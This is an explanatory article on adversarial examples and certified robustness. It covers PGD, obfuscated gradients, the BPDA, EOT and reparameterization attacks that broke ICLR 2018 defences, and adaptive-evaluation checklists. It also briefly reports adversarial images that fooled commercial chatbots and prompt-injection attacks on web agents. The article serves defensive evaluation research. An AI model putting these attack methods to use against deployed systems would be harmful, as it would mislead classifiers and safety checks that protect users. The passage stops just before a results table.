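# Certified robustness under adaptive attacks and gradient obfuscation

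## Adversarial examples, attacks and the two kinds of robustness claim

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning that tries to prove that no small change to a given input can alter a given model's answer. It developed in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly and deliberately to make a well-trained model give a wrong answer. Research groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently reported this weakness in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but most failed soon after publication. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blame much of this on faulty testing. A proof is attractive because it doesn't depend on the tester's skill.

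For a long time the standard demonstrations of adversarial examples were fairly harmless, such as a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. That has changed now that people ask chatbots to check photographs or compare products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a method about ten years old to alter images in ways a person would barely notice, then submitted them to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4.2 and other commercial models. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept sexual images, the attack worked between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

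### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one because a claim without it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

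An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific wrong answer (a targeted attack). A malware writer, for instance, gains only if the detector labels the malicious program harmless.

For capabilities, most research limits the size of the change. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so the change is also a list of numbers, δ. Two measures of its size dominate:

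- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The attacker has one budget to spread over the whole image.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single entry, max |δᵢ|. The attacker may change every value at once, but none by more than the limit.

For an input with only two values, the ℓ2 limit is a circle around the original point and the ℓ∞ limit is a square. Researchers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight brightness levels. For ℓ2, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 each, 100 pixels by 25 each or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of the same length alters each value by about two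 thirds of a level.

The usual limits on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a change of 8/255 in every one of them has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. So a proof that covers ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 does not cover most of the changes allowed under the ℓ∞ limit.

Real attackers have no reason to respect either limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They argue for using it anyway because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against larger ones.

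A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Withholding the weights gives limited protection, because adversarial inputs built against one model can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Zhang and colleagues had only black-box access to the commercial systems, but the adversarial images they built using white-box access to public CLIP models (networks that match images with text) also fooled those systems.

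Defence research normally assumes a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh each time the model runs. Randomized smoothing uses this kind of randomness, so an attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw.

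### Projected gradient descent

Random changes are a poor way to find adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Attackers therefore search deliberately, and their basic tool is projected gradient descent (PGD).

The attack reuses the machinery of training. A loss function, L, gives a large number when the model does badly on the correct label and a small number when it does well. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it:

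1. Start at the original input, or at a random point inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, this gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply.
3. Take a step. Under an ℓ∞ limit, move every value by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project. If the step has left the allowed set, return to the nearest point inside it.
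5. Repeat from step 2, often for dozens of rounds, and then perhaps start again from another random point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sgn ∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y) ),

where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, sgn for the sign and Π for the projection. Take a pixel value of 100, a limit of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would reach 110, and the projection brings it back to 108. Under an ℓ2 limit the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change to the permitted length. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full size and stops.

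Mądry and colleagues tested this search by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss, although isolated points of this kind might exist. Their evidence came from networks with informative gradients. Some defences have obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design makes the gradient missing, wrong or random. Against these defences, PGD can fail even when there are adversarial examples close to the original image.

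Evaluators now tend to run several attacks. The common package, AutoAttack, combines two versions of PGD with different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one that uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

### A ceiling and a floor

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of the allowed set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible in practice for large ones. Researchers instead bound it from above or below, and the two kinds of bound support different claims.

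The evidence for an empirical defence is that attacks on it have failed. The best-known empirical defence is adversarial training, which runs PGD during training and teaches the model to classify the resulting inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 46% attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack they tried. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. An image stops counting as correct once any attack on it succeeds, so adding attacks can only lower the figure. The drop can be enormous for defences with obfuscated gradients, but it was only 0.02 percentage points for the leading CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues list, which scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers added another attack.

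A certified defence comes with a method for proving that the prediction is the same for every input within some distance of a given point. The proven statement is a certificate, and the distance is the certified radius. The method is sound if it never certifies a radius inside which the prediction changes. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong prediction can have a valid certificate.

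Put together, for the same model, test inputs and threat model:

**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy**

Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, because a correctly classified input with a valid certificate has no adversarial example in the allowed set. True robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, because an input with no adversarial example survives every attack. Better attacks lower the measured accuracy under attack and better proofs raise certified accuracy, but neither changes true robust accuracy. If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, either the proof is unsound or the program does not implement it correctly. Probabilistic methods such as randomized smoothing are a partial exception, since they accept a small stated chance of a false certificate.

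The size of the gap matters as much as either end. The numbers below are invented, for two networks and 1,000 test images.

| Invented example | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 58% | 61% | 30 |
| Network B | 12% | 70% | 580 |

Network A's true robust accuracy lies between 58% and 61%, and no future attack within the threat model can reduce its accuracy below 58%. Network B's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 12% and 70%, because each of its 580 undecided images either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is safe, but the proof method was too weak to show it. B might be more robust than A or far less robust, but a reader who looks only at attacked accuracy would pick B. If nobody has certified a network, the lower bound on its robust accuracy is zero.

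The gap between attacked and certified accuracy can differ greatly between real networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 2/255. A network trained against PGD had an attacked accuracy of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of about zero; the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. A network trained for certification had an attacked accuracy of 56.10% and a certified accuracy of 55.99%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 percentage points.

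The near-zero floor probably reflects the verifier more than the PGD-trained network, though the attack results cannot prove this. The PGD-trained network classified more images correctly under attack than the certifiable network did without one (67.49%). Li, Xie and Li (2020) also report in *SoK* that, among models small enough to check exhaustively, networks trained with strong empirical defences can be provably robust to a high degree.

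Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD may miss the worst input, while classical certified training minimises an upper bound. Minimising the upper bound makes networks easier to verify but often reduces their ordinary accuracy. The most successful recent methods combine the two approaches.

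### Three families of certification

*Bound propagation* passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network, layer by layer, and tracks the range each value can take. Mao and colleagues give a toy example: y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2 and the ReLU output between 0 and 2, so y is never negative. *Lipschitz bounds* limit how fast the network's scores can change. If the scores change by at most L times the ℓ2 distance the input moves, the gap between the top two scores divided by L√2 is a certified radius. *Randomized smoothing* runs an ordinary model, the base classifier, on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction, and a theorem converts the size of its majority into a certified ℓ2 radius.

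The first two approaches scale poorly to large networks because they must account for what happens inside the network. Ranges don't record how values depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always zero. This looseness builds up with depth. Lipschitz constants multiply across layers, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, which is usually far too pessimistic. Specially built layers can avoid this, but they restrict the architecture.

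The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the method can use a network of any size that copes with noisy inputs. That is why smoothing was the family of certified defences that scaled to ImageNet, the standard collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the test images they used at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0, when no other certified defence had proved feasible on ImageNet.

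Smoothing is no longer the only method with certified results on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters and reached 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Smoothing is still well ahead at that radius. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report 64%. They tested only 100 images, so that figure is uncertain by roughly nine points either way, but the gap is much larger than that. The Lipschitz network's certificate has no failure probability and needs only one run of the model, whereas Hedayatnia and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies to certify each image.

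## How a defence can hide its gradients without being robust

Obfuscated gradients can make PGD fail without removing a single adversarial example.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a very simple case. Take an ordinary network with no defence and first pass every pixel value through a staircase function,

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c,

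where ceil rounds up to a whole number and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. With c = 255, a value of 0.500 becomes 128/255, and so does 0.501. Because tiny changes in the input usually leave the output where it was, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has nothing to follow. Yet the network is as fragile as before. Images stored with the usual 256 brightness levels pass through the staircase unchanged, so any stored image that fooled the bare network also fools the new one.

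### Masked and obfuscated gradients

The older and broader term for this is gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used it for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, so its answer is constant over whole regions and jumps at their borders. Hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive doesn't remove the sensitivity. An attacker can train a substitute model on the target's answers, use the substitute's gradients to create adversarial images, and try those images on the target.

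A network can also learn to mask its gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained one on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel value, and then attacked it with changes of 0.4. The attack succeeded 43% of the time when they used the network's own gradients, but 71% of the time when they used the gradients of a substitute model that only approximated the network.

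Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that the design of the defence necessarily causes. The staircase qualifies because it flattens the gradient whatever weights the network has. The adversarially trained network doesn't, because its misleading gradient comes only from its learned weights, not its architecture. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the right class, is another borderline case. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) presents evidence that label smoothing can mask gradients without any of the mechanisms that Athalye and colleagues describe.

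Obfuscation can be unintentional. Several of the designers below were trying to clean the image or make the network less linear, and hid the gradient as a side effect.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A defence shatters gradients when it makes them nonexistent or incorrect, usually through an operation with no useful derivative and sometimes through numerical instability. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a defence of this kind, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With l levels, digit k is 1 if the value is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise.

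With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, because the value exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7. The value 0.68 has the same code, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The encoding was meant to break up the network's largely linear response to its input, which, according to one theory, causes adversarial examples. But the code is also constant between thresholds and discontinuous at them.

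Buckman and colleagues adapted PGD to these codes and trained the network against this attack. They reported that this raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. They also reported that images built on a different, ordinary adversarially trained network cut the accuracy to 67%. This should have caused concern, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

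Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the output, and the backward pass works back from the output to the input, multiplying derivatives along the way. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and replaces only the derivative of the troublesome step. If s is that step, f is the rest of the network and ŝ is a differentiable function close to s, then

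∇ₓ f(s(x)) ≈ J(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = s(x),

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of ŝ at x. For thermometer encoding, they chose

ŝₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

At x = 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every entry up recovers the code. The paper prints this as rounding down, evidently a slip, since that would make every entry zero. The first six entries have slope 1 and the rest have slope 0, so the estimated gradient for the pixel is the sum of the network's gradients for the first six digits.

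This estimate is crude because it ignores the seventh digit, which would flip if the pixel rose past 0.7. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, but the errors matter little over many steps. On a thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training, the designers' attack left 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (8/256, practically the usual CIFAR-10 limit). BPDA left 0% at that limit and only 1% at half of it. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

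BPDA is even simpler when the defence cleans the image and returns something close to the original. JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels both do this. The attacker can then pretend on the backward pass that the cleaning step did nothing. In the formula, ŝ(x) = x and J is the identity matrix, which leaves

∇ₓ f(s(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = s(x).

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies the step to the uncleaned one. The forward pass has to keep the real cleaning step, because the attack depends on how the classifier responds to the image it actually receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence, PixelDefend.

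### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Other defences change the image or the network at random each time the model runs. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues resized each 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position inside a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. A strong attack on the undefended Inception-v3 network reduced its accuracy to 0% on images it had originally classified correctly. With random resizing and padding, the network classified 96.9% of the same attacked images correctly.

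That attack did not account for the randomness. Even if an attacker does account for it, the gradient from a single run reflects only one pattern, and the next run will use another. For example, if raising a certain pixel helps the attacker under 60% of patterns and hurts by the same amount under the other 40%, a gradient from one random pattern has the wrong sign 40% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 100 patterns reduces this to about 2%.

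Expectation over Transformation (EOT) uses this average. If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, the attack optimises the expected output instead of the output of one run:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁ to tₖ are fresh draws at every step. The equality holds because, for transformations like these, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

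The technique came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier would label a rifle from any angle, so they averaged over simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise while choosing its colours. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and classified it correctly in two. An attacker faces much the same problem against a randomized defence, with random padding in place of camera angles.

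Xie and colleagues called an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once "computationally impossible" and instead tested against a small fixed set of patterns. Their strongest attack left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. They used EOT, which only needs to sample enough of the patterns, and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

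Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off neurons. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. An EOT attack with ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

The two techniques can also be combined. Guo and colleagues proposed a set of defences that included rebuilding an image from patches of clean images, which is both random and non-differentiable. They attributed much of the defences' strength to the attacker not knowing the random draws. Athalye and colleagues sampled the draws with EOT, used BPDA to treat the rebuilding step as the identity, and reduced accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

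So randomness at run time is no protection in itself. Randomized smoothing is random too, but its guarantee rests on a theorem.

### Optimisation loops and reparameterization

The gradient can also become unusable when a defence performs a long computation on each input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generator, G, which is a network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic image. Before classifying an image x, the defence searches for the z that minimises

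‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z) to the classifier in place of x. The hope is that the generator can produce the handwritten digit but not the adversarial noise on top of it. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points.

An attacker who wants an exact gradient has to work back through all 200 steps, and each step multiplies the gradient by another matrix of derivatives. If each step shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than a billionth of it remains at the end, which is called a vanishing gradient. If each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows by a factor of about 190 million, which is called an exploding gradient.

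Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as an advantage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their classifiers kept 98.8% accuracy under a white-box fast gradient sign attack, and more search steps raised the figure. But the same kind of attack, transferred from substitute models, cut that classifier's accuracy to between 91% and 93%, so the attack with less access worked better, as it did with thermometer encoding. Athalye and colleagues also point to the odd result that a stronger attack with no limit on the size of the change fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time, even though an attacker with no limit can turn a 3 into a 7.

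Reparameterization avoids the loop. Let g be the loop, and find a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The attacker then searches over z and computes gradients through f(h(z)), which contains no loop. For Defense-GAN the natural choice is h = G, because a perfect search would return any image that the generator can already produce. Athalye and colleagues minimised

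‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original. This found an adversarial example for every image. The average ℓ2 change was only 1.46 times as large as the change needed against the undefended classifier.

However, the attack worked only against an idealised version of the defence. The real search is imperfect and moves the adversarial images to other points, which often undoes the attack. This protection depends on the defence doing its stated job badly. Athalye and colleagues went back to BPDA for the real version and could reduce its accuracy only to 55%.

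In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) built a similar defence around a model that estimates how probable an image is. The defence goes through the image value by value and changes each to the most probable value nearby. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks limited to changes of 8 brightness levels. They also tried to attack the whole system by differentiating through every step, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images. The attack took about ten hours to process 100 images. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples against PixelDefend are generally hard to find, and invited others to try.

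Athalye and colleagues attacked a purification defence with BPDA, treating the purification step as the identity, and accuracy fell to 9%. They also argue that a model is no more robust than another if attacks on it take ten times as long but succeed equally often. Later defences purify images with diffusion models, which remove noise in many small steps, and this again makes it hard to compute a correct gradient through a long computation.

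### The ICLR 2018 case study

These attacks came from a single study, in which Athalye and colleagues tested the defences from all nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. They kept to each paper's threat model, so the attacker knew the network and the defence but not the random draws. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the whole test set and counted any wrong answer as a success. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 random images and required a specific, randomly chosen wrong answer, which is harder.

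Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. The table gives each defence's results without any adversarial training its designers proposed adding.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Images | Limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
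| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
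| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues divide their ℓ2 limits by the number of pixels, so these limits are on a different scale from the ℓ∞ ones. For Defense-GAN, 0.005 corresponds to an unnormalised ℓ2 distance of about 4, while fooling the undefended classifier took an average of only 1.45. The paper gives the limit for the input transformations as 0.05 in its text but 0.005 in its table.

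The inventors of local intrinsic dimensionality offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. It detects attacks using the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours. These distances have derivatives, but the neighbours change as the image changes, so following the gradient doesn't help an attacker. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and built images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

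### Why adversarial training survived

Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy for adversarial training against their own strongest attack, so the 47% in this study did not reduce their claim. Adversarial training changes only the network's weights and puts no rounding step, random layer or loop in front of the network, so BPDA, EOT and reparameterization have nothing to get around. Gradient attacks also worked normally on it, succeeding on some images and failing on others. Mądry and colleagues had already run the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for detecting masked gradients.

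Some forms of adversarial training can still mask gradients. The network that Papernot and colleagues trained with single-step attacks had learned to do so. *Auto-ART*, a literature review from 2026, reports that some training settings also cause masking in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, and make the network look more robust than it is. A defence can also survive an attack and still be weak. Cascade adversarial training also held up, but with about 15% accuracy at a limit where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%.

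Designers now routinely use BPDA and EOT to test their own defences. *DRIFT* (2025) applies both to a new randomized defence and compares the defence's computed gradients with slopes measured by changing the input slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports obfuscation in the model it proposes. That model makes a hard choice on the forward pass and uses a soft approximation on the backward pass, much as BPDA does, but the approximation is poor and misleads the attacker. The evaluation therefore adds attacks on two substitute models and one attack that uses no gradients, and takes the lowest accuracy as the result.

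### "None found" and "none exists"

Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR papers that came with proofs, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. The seven-out-of-nine result therefore covers defences whose evidence for robustness was that attacks had failed, and is not a failure rate for defences in general.

A smoothing certificate depends only on the base classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input, which are counted without using gradients. Putting Goodfellow's staircase function in front of the base classifier could make a PGD attack fail, but hiding the gradients this way can't inflate the certificate.

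The two kinds of evidence support different statements about an image x with correct label y:

- None found: this attack, with these settings, returned no δ within the limit that changes the answer.
- None exists: for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the limit, the model assigns x + δ to class y.

The first describes one search, while the second covers every allowed input, and there are far too many of those to check one by one. At a limit of 8 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so the number of allowed images can have 3,780 digits. An attack with 1,000 steps tests about 1,000 of them. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a defender has to rule out every possible attack within the limit.

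Goodfellow makes the same point in terms of distance. If an attack fools a model with a change of length 0.8, the shortest change that fools it is at most 0.8 long, but it could be 0.01. A security guarantee needs a lower bound on that length, such as a proof that no change shorter than 0.3 fools the model.

An estimate of that lower bound cannot replace a proof. CLEVER, a scoring method that Goodfellow examined, samples gradients at random points around an image and uses them to estimate how quickly the model's output can change. With the staircase in place, almost every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER is meant only for functions without sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very narrow ramps, which random samples almost always miss. The network then gets a high robustness score, although the same adversarial images still fool it.

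## Adaptive attacks and what evaluation protocols can show

The attacks that broke the 2018 defences were adaptive, meaning that the attacker built them after the defence was fully specified, using knowledge of how it worked. Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it against adaptive attacks first, but it is easy to run an attack that only looks adaptive.

### What counts as adaptive

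Making an attack stronger does not necessarily make it adaptive. For example, running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of ten strengthens the attack but does not tailor it to the defence being tested.

An attack can also be adaptive without being stronger in general. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, attacked a defence called AAA, which protects models that show users a score for each class. A black-box attacker usually tries small changes to the image and keeps those that shrink the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. AAA leaves the predicted class unchanged but alters the scores, so that over some ranges the reported margin rises while the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues' only change to the standard attack was to switch between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever the attack stopped making progress. Accuracy under attack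 on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Against an undefended model, switching would only undo the attack's own progress.

This attacker knew how the defence worked but saw only the scores, so an adaptive attack need not be a white-box attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker knows a defence's prompts and decision rules, but not its weights or gradients.

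*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how it should change. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its designers attacked it with BPDA, treating the reconstruction as if it did nothing when computing gradients, which was reasonable. But they didn't average the gradient over the random deletions, so each step of the attack followed a gradient that applied to only one pattern of missing pixels.

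### Combining the results of several attacks

Evaluators who run several attacks should combine the results image by image. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after attack j, and 0 if it doesn't. For n images, the per-input worst-case accuracy is

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ.

Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack j, and 0 otherwise. The per-image worst-case accuracy, (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ, counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. It can be much lower than the accuracy under the single best attack, minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ. Suppose one attack causes errors on images 1 to 60 out of 100 and another causes errors on images 41 to 100. Accuracy is 40% under each attack alone, but the per-image worst-case accuracy is 0%, because the model misclassifies every image under at least one attack.

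Testing a defence with several attacks helps only if the attacks differ. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, Ensemble Diversity, trains several networks to spread probability differently over the wrong classes. Its designers tested it with many attacks, but three of the main ones were close variants of PGD, each with only ten steps. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Further steps made no difference, which suggested that the attack had converged.

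Running the attack three times on each image left 7% of images correctly classified. Tramèr and colleagues then used a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the images the model still classified correctly reduced accuracy to 0%.

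### Warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye et al. (2018) listed five signs that an attack is failing because the gradients are masked. Each is a result that could not occur if the attacks were working properly.

An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, the gradient is not a useful guide for the attack. A white-box attack should likewise do at least as well as a black-box attack, because an attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack. The papers that introduced thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN both reported black-box attacks that beat white-box attacks.

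An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and a large enough limit has nearly the same effect. Verma and Swami's defence based on error-correcting codes reportedly kept almost 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, with pixel values spanning a range of 1. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so the model must give every image the same answer. With ten equally common classes, its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%.

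The designers had taken the falling accuracy curve as evidence that their defense did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the chain, used a different loss, targeted each wrong class in turn and restarted the attack several times. Accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

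A useful gradient should guide an attack better than chance, so if random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, that is a sign of gradient obfuscation. The sign is harder to interpret when the model itself is random. On one such defence, a classifier built from generative models, trying a few thousand random changes per image pushed MNIST accuracy below 50%. But the model also misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time when it ran on them repeatedly, so many of the "adversarial" images were misclassified because of the model's randomness, not the changes.

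Finally, a larger perturbation limit should make the attack succeed more often, until it always succeeds. Every change allowed at a limit of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows. If accuracy under attack levels off well above zero, the attack is failing to find changes that would work. An evaluation at a single limit cannot reveal this, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) presents evidence that such evaluations are brittle.

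### A defence that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masking. Other researchers nevertheless began to use it as a checklist, and concluded that a defence's robustness was real if it showed none of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use the list this way and offers a counterexample.

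The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds Gaussian noise inside the network each time it runs. A value v in a weight matrix or layer output becomes

v + α · η,

where η is the noise and α is a scale that the network learns during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without PNI on ImageNet photographs, then attacked them with ten-step PGD. They attacked the noisy networks a second time using EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 noise draws for the ResNet-50 networks and five for the DeiT-S networks, a type of transformer. The table gives the results for the version of PNI that learns one noise scale per weight matrix.

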